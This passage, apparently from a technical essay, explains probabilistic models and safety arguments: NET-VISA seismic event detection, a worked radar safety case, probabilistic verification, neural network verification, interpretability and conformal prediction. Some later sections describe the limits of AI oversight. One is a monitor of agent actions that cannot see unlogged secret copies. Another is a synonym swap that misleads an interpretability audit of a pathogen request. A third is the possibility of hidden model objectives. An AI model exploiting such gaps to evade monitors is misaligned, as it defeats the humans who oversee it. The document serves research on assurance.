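The effect on the analysts' final list was much smaller. In the 1,200 days after mid-January 2018, their full list contained 4.6% more events than in the 1,200 days before, an increase of six or seven a day. The number of events they added with the scanning tools rose by 17.9% over the same period. Analysts had already been finding most of Global Association's missed events by hand, so halving the misses at the automatic stage could not add nearly as many events to the final list. The comparison also has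 no control group, so changes in the Earth's activity or in the stations could account for part of the 4.6%, although an earlier 1,200-day period gives some idea of the natural variation.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from complete outsiders. Arora and Russell co-authored the 2019 presentation, and the other evaluations mostly come from CTBTO staff. The staff have a reason to be critical, though, because a bad automatic bulletin would give them more work.

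### Would it miss a test in a quiet region?

During the evaluation, people asked whether NET-VISA would miss an explosion in a place without earthquakes. This is an obvious concern because only a thousandth of the location prior is uniform. In an area with no past events, the log score is therefore 6.9 lower than if every place were equally probable.

North Korea's test in February 2013 had a log score of 821.5, to which the location contributed −12.7. The least probable location of any event in that year's data had a score of −23.8. If the test had taken place there and produced the same detections, it would still have scored about 810, far above zero.

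This answer is convincing for an explosion that many stations detect clearly, although the North Korean example did not quite test an unknown location, since North Korea had tested at the same site in 2006 and 2009. For a faint event, the location can determine whether NET-VISA keeps the event. In the example from north of New Zealand, NET-VISA's location had a prior score of −9.9 and Global Association's had −17.2. With equally good detections, an event with a total score of 5 at the first location would score −2.3 at the second, and NET-VISA would delete it.

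That is correct reasoning about probability, because a faint coincidence in a quiet region is usually noise. But the treaty's purpose is to detect explosions, and missing one would matter far more than missing a small earthquake. Raising the uniform share from 0.1% to 1% would give events in empty regions 2.3 more points and events elsewhere about 0.01 fewer, but it would also produce more false events in quiet places. Member states could debate the size of that share without knowing anything about the search algorithm.

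Global Association had detected every announced North Korean test since 2006, so its replacement has to do at least as well. Le Bras and colleagues' plans included two artificial stress tests, one with an explosion where the network is least sensitive and one with an explosion close to a large aftershock sequence. The second would test a known weakness of the 2013 model, which assumes that events are independent and that detection probabilities stay constant. After the Tohoku earthquake, aftershocks in that area alone were five times as frequent as events normally are worldwide. A large earthquake can also raise the background noise so much that most stations barely detect some aftershocks of magnitude 6.

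### Patterns that the scores did not explain

A score shows why NET-VISA accepted a particular event, but it is less helpful for explaining patterns across thousands of events. Between July 2018 and September 2019, NET-VISA listed 3,188 events in a region around Greece and Turkey and Global Association listed 1,478, a ratio of 2.16 compared with 1.16 worldwide. The most likely reason is an auxiliary station on Crete, which contributed 5,050 detections to NET-VISA's events and 331 to Global Association's. Analysts confirmed some of the additional events. Nobody had studied the region closely enough to establish the cause, even though the model's equations had been public for years.

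NET-VISA may also place some events too deep. The original prior treats all depths as equally probable, so it gives a probability of only 14% to depths of less than 100 km, whereas 83% of the events in the analysts' list for March 2009 were that shallow. In operation, NET-VISA has listed many more events of magnitude 4 and above at depths of 100 to 300 km than Global Association has, without a matching increase in the analysts' list. If the operational version still uses the original prior, that may be part of the reason. For the treaty, placing a shallow event too deep is a more serious mistake than the reverse, because nobody can set off a bomb 200 km underground, so a test placed at that depth could be mistaken for an earthquake. Analysts review the depths, so they may correct such errors before the official bulletin is published.

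NET-VISA also forms some events that don't meet the CTBTO's official definition of an event. In *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments*, Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) found that NET-VISA performed better than Global Association, but that enforcing the definition reduced its performance by 5%. Both work at Geoscience Australia, though Spiliopoulos had previously co-written an evaluation with NET-VISA's developers. The paper suggests revising the definition, which dates from before the treaty and was partly meant to limit the analysts' workload. The share of analyst-confirmed events that don't meet it rose from 4% in 2002 to 26% in 2022, as the number of stations grew.

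An assessor would have to treat the definition as a requirement separate from the model. NET-VISA searches for the most probable explanation, but its probabilities don't guarantee that this explanation satisfies the rule about three primary stations. Engineers can filter the output, but then the published results for the unfiltered system no longer apply.

### Weekly retraining and the decision to switch

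Until recently, NET-VISA relearned most of its seismic parameters every week from the last 60 days of the analysts' list. This kept the model up to date when a station became noisier or stopped working, but it also meant that the version tested in January was not the one running in June.

The training data are also biased, because an event gets into the analysts' list only if several stations detected it. The learned chance of detecting weak events is therefore probably too high, and silent stations then count too heavily against a weak event. Since 2018 the list has also included NET-VISA events that analysts accepted, so if they repeatedly accept the same kind of mistake, the next week's model could assign it a higher probability.

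CTBTO's experts had a more practical worry, that an error during the weekly training could interrupt operations. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues tested a version with fixed parameters estimated from about ten years of data. Over eight weeks, it found 78.0% of the events in the analysts' full list, while the regularly retrained version found 77.0%. A combined error measure, which counts a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one, fell from 0.233 to 0.228. These gains are small, but they suggest that fixing the parameters does not reduce accuracy. With fixed parameters, an assessor can test exactly the version that will run for the next year. The developers, Arora and Russell, are also co-authors of this paper.

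The organisation took several years to decide on a full replacement. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of the complete processing chain with additional criteria for screening events. In September 2025, Shashkin and colleagues still described NET-VISA's events as additions to the standard lists.

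In the same year, Working Group B, where member states deal with verification, approved the bulletin from the latest version of NET-VISA, with long-term parameters, as the analysts' new starting point. The annual report, published in June 2026, describes this as a plan to replace the current event-formation algorithm, Global Association, and gives no date for the change. Up to then, NET-VISA's documented use was as a supplement.

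Researchers are also working on the step before NET-VISA, where software turns raw recordings into detections. Steinberg and Gaebler (2025), in *Deep learning based phase picking on seismological IMS stations*, retrained two neural networks, PhaseNet and EQTransformer, to pick out seismic waves in the monitoring network's data, using good-quality arrival times from the reviewed bulletins of 2013 to 2023. If the CTBTO adopted such a neural network, NET-VISA's model would remain readable, but its evidence would come from an unreadable component. The rates of false detections and the timing errors would also change, so engineers would have to re-estimate both before they could trust the scores.

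For that step, the developers plan to extend the probabilistic model down to the raw signal. Signals too weak to count as detections could then still contribute evidence. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) presents SIGVISA, which models the waveforms themselves and reduced the average location error to a quarter. The CTBTO has not put SIGVISA into operation.

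## Building a safety argument from the model

People decide what to do about the events NET-VISA lists, but the radar tool would itself decide when a pilot may descend, so its engineer's safety argument has to cover the tool's behaviour as well as its probabilities. Suppose the aviation authority accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 per clearance.

### A safety property over possible worlds

The engineer starts with a sentence that is either true or false in each possible world: when the tool clears a descent, the planned path contains no aircraft that the tool has not inferred. The risk of a clearance is the total posterior probability of the worlds where the sentence is false.

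In BLOG, a first version for a path from km 45 to km 55 asks about aircraft in the path that produced no blip:

```
query size({a for Aircraft a:
  InFlight(a, @0) & X(a, @0) > 45 & X(a, @0) < 55
  & size({b for Blip b: Source(b) == a & Time(b) == @0}) == 0}) > 0;
```

With an average of five aircraft at the first sweep, the probability that the radar has missed at least one aircraft in the path is 4.9%. The radar misses an average of 0.5 aircraft in 100 km, so it misses an average of 0.05 in the 10 km of the path, and 1 − e^(−0.05) = 0.049.

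The query works because `Aircraft a` covers every aircraft that exists in a world, including those with no name and no blip. A closed list of tracks has no entry for such an aircraft, and nobody could state the property in the Pyro program that models only pixels.

The full property also covers aircraft whose blips the tool classified as false echoes. To include these aircraft, the engineer replaces the last condition with a test of whether an aircraft is on the tool's list.

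### Looking as an action

The tool can also wait for more sweeps. The chance that the path contains an aircraft that has never produced a blip falls quickly at first:

| Sweeps so far | Chance of a never-seen aircraft in the path |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 0.59% |
| 3 | 0.16% |
| 4 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 0.11% |

The risk then stops falling because, in the model, an average of 0.1 new aircraft appear somewhere in the corridor on each sweep. A tenth of those appear in the path and the radar misses a tenth of them, so new arrivals alone leave an average of 0.001 undetected aircraft in the path. Waiting longer therefore cannot reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000. A second sensor would, if the tool could point it at the path just before the clearance. If that sensor finds 99% of aircraft and its misses are independent of the radar's, the risk drops to about 1 in 90,000.

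The standard framework for such choices is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds actions and rewards to a model of a changing world that the agent only partly observes. The agent keeps a posterior over states, called its belief, and a policy assigns an action to each belief. Looking is worthwhile when the expected reward gained from a better belief exceeds the reward lost to the delay. According to *Tru-POMDP* (2025), an ordinary POMDP needs a specification of all possible states, actions and observations, which limits it to closed domains.

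*First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2014) removed that limit by extending a declarative probabilistic language to decisions. The difficulty is that a plan can refer to objects the agent has no way to detect. Every aircraft in a generated world has an identity, so "steer around the aircraft that the radar missed" has a clear meaning in each world, but no controller could carry it out. Srivastava and colleagues define the decision problem so that it is provably consistent with what the agent's sensors and actuators can do. Their solver, a variant of a standard approximate method, handles cases such as seeing a new object and picking it up, which earlier systems could not represent.

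An optimal policy can be unsafe. If each sweep of delay carries a penalty of 1 and a clearance into an occupied path carries a penalty of 1,000, the first wait saves 43, the second saves 4.3 and the third only 0.4. The best policy is therefore to clear after three sweeps, at a risk of 0.16%, which is sixteen times the authority's limit. The engineer has to impose the limit separately or raise the penalty for an accident until the policy meets the limit.

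Planning also takes more computation as the number of objects grows. *Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments* (2026) says that planning is hard to scale to large environments because the planner must maintain beliefs about several objects over long periods. In *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026), a robot looks for one object among an unknown number of obstacles. Its beliefs about different objects affect one another, so it cannot simply track each one separately.

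*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to what people want, extending Russell's assistance games by letting the number of a person's goals vary. For example, someone who asks for cake ingredients may later want a vanilla cake for twelve, then add that it must contain no dairy. A language model proposes and ranks the goals, and the paper does not claim that this procedure converges or is optimal. An assessor could read the agent's list of goals but would have little reason to trust the probabilities attached to them.

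### Proofs about every run

A posterior describes one situation, so to make a claim about a year of operation, the engineer has to put the radar model and the tool's decision rule into one program and bound the probability that a run ever violates the property.

Probabilistic model checking explores a program's states to check whether the risk of a violation stays below a limit. *Bounded Model Checking for Probabilistic Programs* (Jansen, Dehnert and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that executes a program step by step and builds a growing graph of its states. Each state records the values of the variables and the part of the program still to run. The total probability of the violations found so far never falls as the graph grows. A partial graph can therefore prove that the risk exceeds the limit, but proving that the risk stays below it requires the complete graph.

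If every run ends, the engineer can derive an upper bound on the risk from the probability of a safe ending. If a partial graph is enough to prove that this probability is at least 0.9999, the risk is at most 0.0001. For a radar that never stops, this method requires a fixed period, such as one hour.

Jansen and colleagues tested five kinds of program and explored up to three million states. The largest graph they completed had about a million states, roughly twice the number of distinct configurations in the small burglary model. Their closest example to an unknown number of objects was a predator-prey model, whose populations have no fixed maximum. After exploring a million states, the tool had shown that one species dies out with probability at least 0.98, where the true value is 1. But that program only counts the animals of each species and gives individual animals no position or identity.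 On a program about collecting ten different coupons, the tool ran for an hour without producing a useful bound.

*Omega-regular* properties concern runs that never end. They include "always", "eventually" and "again and again", as in "the tool always returns to an up-to-date list of aircraft". *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that such properties hold, including their probability given evidence about the run.

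Their main instrument is a *barrier certificate*, a function of the program's state that is never negative, is at least 1 wherever the property fails, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a failure is then at most the function's starting value. For example, suppose an aircraft is d kilometres from a forbidden zone, and each sweep it moves one kilometre closer with probability 1/4 or one kilometre away with probability 3/4. The function 3^(−d) equals 1 at the edge of the zone, and its average after one step is

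(1/4) × 3^(−(d−1)) + (3/4) × 3^(−(d+1)) = 3^(−d).

This proves, without listing any states, that an aircraft starting nine kilometres away has at most a 1 in 19,683 chance of ever entering the zone.

Wang and colleagues' software searches for certificates automatically among polynomials. They applied it to five small programs, all with loops of unlimited length and a fixed set of numeric variables. None had an unbounded number of objects with properties of their own. Three of their results on 16 properties show the range:

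| Program and property | Simulated probability | Certified bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE2, the narrowest of the 16 intervals | 0.938 | 0.936 to 0.977 | 49 minutes |
| ex3, a variable eventually reaches 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 to 0.754 | 17 minutes |
| ex3, the same and a counter reaches 2 | 0.249 | 0.174 to 0.373 | 8 hours |

The first interval is four percentage points wide. In a separate test of the software's settings, the bounds for another RE2 property were within two points of each other, which is still far too coarse for a limit of 1 in 10,000. Conditioning on evidence can widen the bounds further. One conditional probability, estimated at 0.40 by simulation, had bounds of 0.26 and 0.71.

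With one setting, the software returned a lower bound of 0.508 for a probability that simulation estimated at 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to rounding in the numerical solver and say that they do not affect the method's soundness. The soundness theorem does still hold, but an assessor receives the computed bound, which rounding can make wrong, so a separate program should check each certificate in exact arithmetic.

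To use either method on the radar model, an engineer would first have to represent the aircraft with a few counters, such as the number of unseen aircraft in the path, and prove that this reduction is faithful to the original model. For a model this simple, a pocket calculator would work just as well, because the number of never-seen aircraft follows a Poisson distribution.

### What 30,000 samples can establish

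Sampling does not require this reduction to counters. As in simulation-based calibration, the engineer generates worlds and simulates their blips, but she then runs the whole tool on the blips and checks the property against the world that produced them. The run includes the tool's inference engine, so the check also reflects the engine's errors.

If the true risk were ε, then N independent runs would all pass with probability (1 − ε)^N. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, that probability must be at most 0.05:

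N ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.9999 = 29,956.

About 30,000 runs without a violation are therefore enough. If one run fails, the engineer needs about 47,400 runs in total, and she has to set this number in advance. If she repairs the tool after a failure, she needs fresh samples. If the current radar tool cleared every descent after ten sweeps without using a second sensor, it would fail about 33 times in 30,000 runs.

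He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, use the same formula in a proposal for robots and self-driving cars. They argue that proving such systems safe in every situation is infeasible, and that developers should instead prove that the risk is below a stated threshold. The thresholds they cite range from 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. Demonstrating the aircraft threshold would take three billion simulated hours without a failure, or 95 years of computing at one simulated hour per second, which is why they recommend methods that concentrate on rare dangerous cases.

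Because all these samples come from the model, he and his colleagues add three errors to the observed failure rate: the statistical error, the difference between the simulated and real machines, and the difference between the simulated and real environments. The proof applies to the real system only if the sum is below the threshold.

A simpler version treats the model as either adequate or inadequate on a given day:

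total risk ≤ risk if the model is adequate + probability that it is inadequate.

With a proven risk of 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of inadequacy, the total is at most 1.01%. Improving the proof a hundredfold reduces this to 1.0001%. **Unless the engineer can put the chance of an inadequate model well below 1 in 100, a better proof adds almost nothing.**

Evidence about adequacy accumulates slowly. About 300 independent days without a serious mismatch would give 95% confidence that the chance of an inadequate day is below 1 in 100. Getting below 1 in 10,000 the same way would take 82 years.

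The sum overstates the risk because it counts every inadequate day as an accident. If a fallback prevents harm on 95% of such days, those days add 1 in 2,000 to the sum. But the argument then needs evidence that the fallback works, and the alarms that Chatha and colleagues tested on epidemic models failed to detect wrong models more than half the time.

He and colleagues disagree with Russell about which kind of environment model to use. They argue that explicit assumptions are very hard to get right in complex environments, and that bounds broad enough to cover every odd case are too cautious to be useful. They would rather sample from models learned from data, including generative AI. Such a model may imitate city traffic better than anything an engineer could write, but they concede that the gap between a learned distribution and reality is hard to quantify. A specialist also could not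 read through the learned model and object to a particular line. The explicit model seems preferable for a radar corridor, but the choice is much less obvious for a household robot, which has to deal with unknown objects of every kind.

### Failures that occur together

The second sensor reduced the risk to 1 in 90,000 only because its misses were independent of the radar's. If heavy rain blinded both, the risk could remain at 0.11%. The same problem arises with software agents, and *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) bounds the risk without assuming independence.

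Their monitor examines each action that an AI agent proposes, before the action takes place. In their example, an agent removes private data from file A, merges the result with file B and emails it to an outsider. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. A leak occurs if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive. With independent events, the probability is

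0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the redaction might fail only on sensitive files, and only when B is harmless. The probability is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.300, the highest value consistent with the three numbers. A monitor that blocks anything at 30% or above would allow the email under the first calculation but block it under this one.

Finding the exact worst case takes exponential time, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute a proven upper bound instead. They compared the bound with the exact worst case on two sets of recorded agent runs, which had 197 and 377 runs before they excluded the more complex ones. As the proof guarantees, the monitor blocked every action whose worst-case risk was over the limit. At least 98% of its blocks were correct at every limit tested. The monitor took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

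Sampling with independent events caught only 60% of the risky actions in the first set at a limit of 20%. Most of the shortfall arose because the sampler drew each probability from a range instead of using the upper end, not because it treated events as independent. With the upper ends, it caught 96% at the same limit, but only 83% at a limit of 50%.

The researchers generated the input probabilities at random, so these results test only the calculation. The method also assumes that an attacker cannot make the tools fail more often. On long runs the bound can drift up to 100%, and the monitor then blocks everything. The monitor covers only files in the record of the run, so it works in a closed universe and cannot assign a probability to a secret copy that nobody logged.

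### The assurance case, and one changed line

An *assurance case*, or safety case, collects such results into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists quantitative verification among the techniques that could support one, but says that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. A safety argument is far easier to make for the radar tool, but even there a small change can invalidate much of it.

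Nearly all of the remaining 0.11% comes from the line that lets new aircraft appear anywhere. Suppose the engineer decides that traffic enters only at the ends. She keeps the aircraft present at the first sweep spread over the whole corridor but starts all later ones at km 0 or km 100. The chance that a never-seen aircraft is in the path after four sweeps falls to about 1 in 20,000, and the tool meets its target.

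The model still uses the old line for movement, so each aircraft moves about 2 km per sweep in a random direction. After 50 sweeps, a typical aircraft is only 14 km from where it entered. Under this model, the middle of the corridor is almost empty once the first aircraft have left, and a single blip at km 50 has a 23% probability of being real instead of 90%. The change that met the target has made the tool more likely to dismiss real aircraft. Checking the full property, which uses the tool's own list, would reveal this, but the query for aircraft without blips would not.

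| Claim in the case | Evidence | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The property and its limit are the right ones | Agreement with the aviation authority | Keep |
| The program defines one distribution | Dependency check; test in metres and kilometres | Rerun, which takes minutes |
| The engine computes the posterior accurately | Small exact cases, calibration, guaranteed bounds | Rerun; review any move that places new aircraft at random |
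| The model fits the corridor | Test flights, counts of false echoes, held-out traffic | Keep the measurements; score the held-out traffic again; add evidence on where aircraft enter |
| The risk per clearance is below the limit | Calculation, or 30,000 simulated runs | Redo completely |
| A fallback works when the model is wrong | Alarm tests with birds, rain and other surprises | Recalculate the alarm's threshold and repeat |

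The readable model helps in the fourth row. The test flights measured the chance of detection, which has its own line in the program, so their results remain valid. The last two rows depend on the whole program, so the engineer has to repeat that work even though the program is divided into separate lines. If a system relearned its parameters every week, as NET-VISA did until recently, the engineer would have to repeat most of the work in the table every week.

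### Scenic: programs that write the tests

Probabilistic programs can also contribute to an assurance case when the system under test contains neural networks and has no readable model of its own. Daniel Fremont, Sanjit Seshia and colleagues introduced Scenic in 2019 as a language for describing random scenes, which a simulator then turns into tests. Apart from a header that loads the road map, a simple scenario looks like this:

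```
ego = new Car on road
walker = new Pedestrian ahead of ego by Range(10, 30)
require walker in intersection
```

The car under test is `ego`. Scenic draws positions at random and discards scenes that break the `require` line. It doesn't need a posterior over hidden objects, because the program places every object and so the tester always knows the true world.

In 2020, Fremont, Seshia and colleagues used Scenic to find test cases for a self-driving car in simulation, then repeated some of them with the real car on a test track. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. Simulation was therefore good at finding cases worth testing on the track. But about one in fifteen of the cases that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track, and the number of track runs was small, so 30,000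 simulated successes could not have supported a claim that the real car had a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Scenic also relies on the person who writes the scenario to account for unknown objects. The program above puts exactly one pedestrian in every scene, and the original language did not let random values control loops or branches. A tester who wants zero to twenty pedestrians has to generate a family of scenarios, and a kind of object that nobody thought to include will not appear in any of them.

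## What can be checked here that cannot be checked in a trained neural network

Scenic tests a car's neural networks from the outside, but a trained network has a meaning as exact as a BLOG model's. It is a function from inputs to outputs. With one hidden layer, the function is

f(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where x lists the pixels of a picture, and training sets the numbers in the W's and b's. Anyone who has those numbers can compute the output for any picture. When Russell called such systems black boxes in his Senate testimony, he meant that people can examine the internals but largely cannot understand them.

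A trained network usually has no parts that someone has declared to stand for objects. Suppose a detector network draws boxes around the pedestrians in a camera image, and an assessor wants the probability that a pedestrian is present but has no box. The network's definition refers only to pixels, weights and boxes, and none of these stands for a pedestrian without a box, so the assessor cannot state the property in terms of the network alone.

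A small open-universe program can state it, by treating the network's boxes the way the radar model treats blips:

```
query size({p for Pedestrian p:
  size({b for Box b: Source(b) == p}) == 0}) > 0;
```

If a program assumes that the number of pedestrians at the crossing follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two, and that the detector misses each one independently with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one missed pedestrian is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%, regardless of how many boxes the detector draws. An engineer could also train a network to output a number labelled "chance of a missed pedestrian", but someone would have to test whether the number matched its label. The program's 18% follows from two assumptions that a reader can dispute.

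### Six checks side by side

| Question | Open-universe program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system take to exist? | Read the types and number statements, then query any object | Read the outputs, or search for internal features and test what activates them |
| Why did it reach this answer? | Split the score of a world into terms, one for each assumption used | Build an approximate graph of influences for one input |
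| What would it conclude from other evidence? | Condition on any statement in the model's vocabulary and run inference again | Run the network on another input, or prove a bound for a whole region of inputs |
| Can one assumption change alone? | Edit its line, then repeat the tests that depend on the whole program | Retrain, which may change any answer |
| Does the answer follow from the assumptions? | Test the inference engine or bound its error | Nothing to compare with, unless someone states what the network should approximate |
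| Do the assumptions hold? | Compare individual assumptions and overall predictions with data | Compare overall predictions with data |

The network has a clear advantage when given a new picture, because it computes its output in a single pass, exact up to rounding, while a program's engine has to approximate a new posterior. But the program can also take new kinds of evidence. If a guard phones to report that exactly three people are crossing, the engineer can add one `obs` line. A detector that takes only pictures has no input for the phone call. A language model would accept the guard's sentence, but nobody could read off how much weight it gives the report.

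The fifth row is partly an advantage for the network, which cannot fail because of a stuck random walk. But it also means that an assessor cannot tell whether the network's error came from a wrong assumption or a wrong calculation. For NET-VISA's New Zealand event, the scores made it possible to tell the two apart.

### What verifiers can prove about a network

Neural network verification proves a statement about the output for every input in a region, which testing could never cover. A network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons is enough to show the method:

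h₁ = max(0, x + 1), h₂ = max(0, x), y = h₁ − h₂.

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Bounding each neuron separately puts h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, which only shows that y is at most 2. So the verifier splits the region at x = 0. When x ≤ 0, h₂ is 0 and y = x + 1, which is at most 1. When x > 0, both neurons are active and y = (x + 1) − x = 1. Therefore y is at most 1 across the whole region, which proves the property.

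This is called branch and bound. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a useful tool needs bounds tight enough to settle most of them without splitting.

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. The main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and 24 in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. Its results varied widely with the type of network:

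| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision advice for aircraft (13,000 parameters) | Suitable advice throughout a region of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, image classifier (138 million parameters) | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers (about 70,000 parameters) | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
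| Reduced version of the object detector YOLOv2 | Same object still detected | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | Same sign after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. In the first attempts, tasks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds each. A pilot can also understand the properties, because the five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. So a network can have declared parts, at least at its inputs and outputs. But the inputs always describe exactly one other aircraft. This is a closed universe, so no property of the network can refer to an aircraft that no sensor has detected.

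The YOLO property is the closest to the missed-pedestrian case. A proof of it shows that for every picture within a small distance of a given one, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. Someone first has to choose the picture and the object the detector should keep finding, and the proof doesn't cover pictures beyond that distance.

An engineer can state a property in terms of the physical scene by attaching a second network that generates images of it. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the inputs are an aircraft's sideways position on a taxiway, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The second network turns these into a camera image, and a controller computes a steering command from the image. The task is to prove that the command stays within a margin of a simpler linear rule. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, proving 59 and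 finding a counterexample in the other.

One can therefore prove some things about an image network in terms of the real state of the world, but the proof needs a model of how the world produces images. In this benchmark, that model is itself a trained network. If that network never generates an image of a truck on the taxiway, the proof does not cover that case. An open-universe program similarly does not cover types of object it does not declare, but a reviewer can find this gap by reading the list of types.

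#### The reliability and reach of the proofs

Verification tools also make mistakes. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers or for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate received 955 penalties, partly because of a late bug in its counterexample files. NeuralSAT received 94, and α,β-CROWN received one.

Some wrong proofs may also have gone undetected. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks. The organisers penalise a wrong proof only if another tool produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed any image for which their own search had found a counterexample. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The organisers' long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

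Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. The competition's organisers list an image classifier, trained for provable robustness, that is right on 83.5% of ordinary test images and provably right under small pixel changes on 66.0%. On a harder set of images, the same type of network achieves 41.2% and 27.8%.

Language models are even harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that one cannot verify a property by treating the model as a sealed box and trying every text, because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten pieces. A proof needs a structured set of inputs, such as all texts that fit a given pattern, and a way to handle the whole set at once. Size is also an obstacle. In 2023, Russell gave ChatGPT's size as 175 billion parameters, more than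 a thousand times VGG-16's 138 million.

### Explanations of a network's answer

The explanation of a NET-VISA event is the calculation itself, a sum with separate terms for the prior and the stations. For a language model, researchers first have to build something they can read. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses the common method, *circuit tracing*. It replaces the model's dense layers with *transcoders*, wider layers in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by the texts that activate it. For one prompt, the method then draws a graph in which the arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

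A = a × w,

where a is the activation of s and w is its linear effect on t. A feature with activation 2 and effect 0.3 contributes 0.6.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that the resulting graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The graph also describes the replacement, which may behave differently from the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, tests for this by switching off a feature in the unmodified model and comparing the actual change with the change predicted from the graph. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures how much of a model's behaviour a small circuit reproduces, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a fully disabled one scores 0. With one discovery method and circuits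 5% of the full size, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3, including four at zero or less, on the same kind of data used to find them.

Rewording a language model's input can change the explanation of its behavior even if the meaning stays the same. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences for five families of language models and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture". After a synonym swap, the main features concern workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

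Averaged across layers, the overlap was equivalent to keeping about 11 to 18 of the 20 features after one word was replaced, and about 5 to 14 after a complete rewording, depending on the model. Some of this change comes from the models rather than the explanations. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

Ladner and Althoff used a network verifier to bound the difference between one layer of GPT-2 and its readable replacement for every mixture of synonyms. Retraining the replacement with verification in mind cut the proven bound by about 90%. Even so, they could verify only two or three of the top 20 features as staying active. They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model.

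Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read from the start. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights are zero. The circuits they isolated for simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable dense models. These circuits are part of the model itself, so the explanation does not rely on a replacement model. Ladner and Althoff note that such methods do not yet scale to frontier language models.

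In 2023, Russell told the Senate that language models may be forming objectives of their own and that "we have no way to find out what they are". That is less true now, because researchers can propose that a feature represents a goal, change its activation and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. But they have explanations for only a quarter of prompts, so they cannot rule out an objective that nobody thought to look for.

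### A guarantee that needs no model

*Conformal prediction* gives any predictor a margin of error, whether the predictor is a network, a BLOG model or a guess. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian. The engineer takes n test cases with known distances, lists the network's errors by size, and uses the error in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the margin, where α is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3.2 metres, the engineer reports each new estimate as plus or minus 3.2 metres, and the true distance lies inside at least 90% of the time.

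This guarantee assumes only that the new case and the test cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally probable. It doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it removes one argument for readable models. An assessor who only wants a reliable margin for distances doesn't need to know how the network produces them.

But the 90% is an average over all cases, so if fog is rare, the margin could fail half the time in fog. A small failure rate also requires a lot of data, at least 9,999 cases for α = 1 in 10,000. Errors can only be measured for pedestrians whose distance is known, so the list leaves out pedestrians that every sensor missed.

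Two tools in the 2026 competition use a version of this method for networks too large for their exact techniques. Ladner and colleagues note that it provides only probabilistic guarantees. Even if a network is very likely to behave correctly on a randomly drawn input, an attacker who searches for a bad input may still find one.

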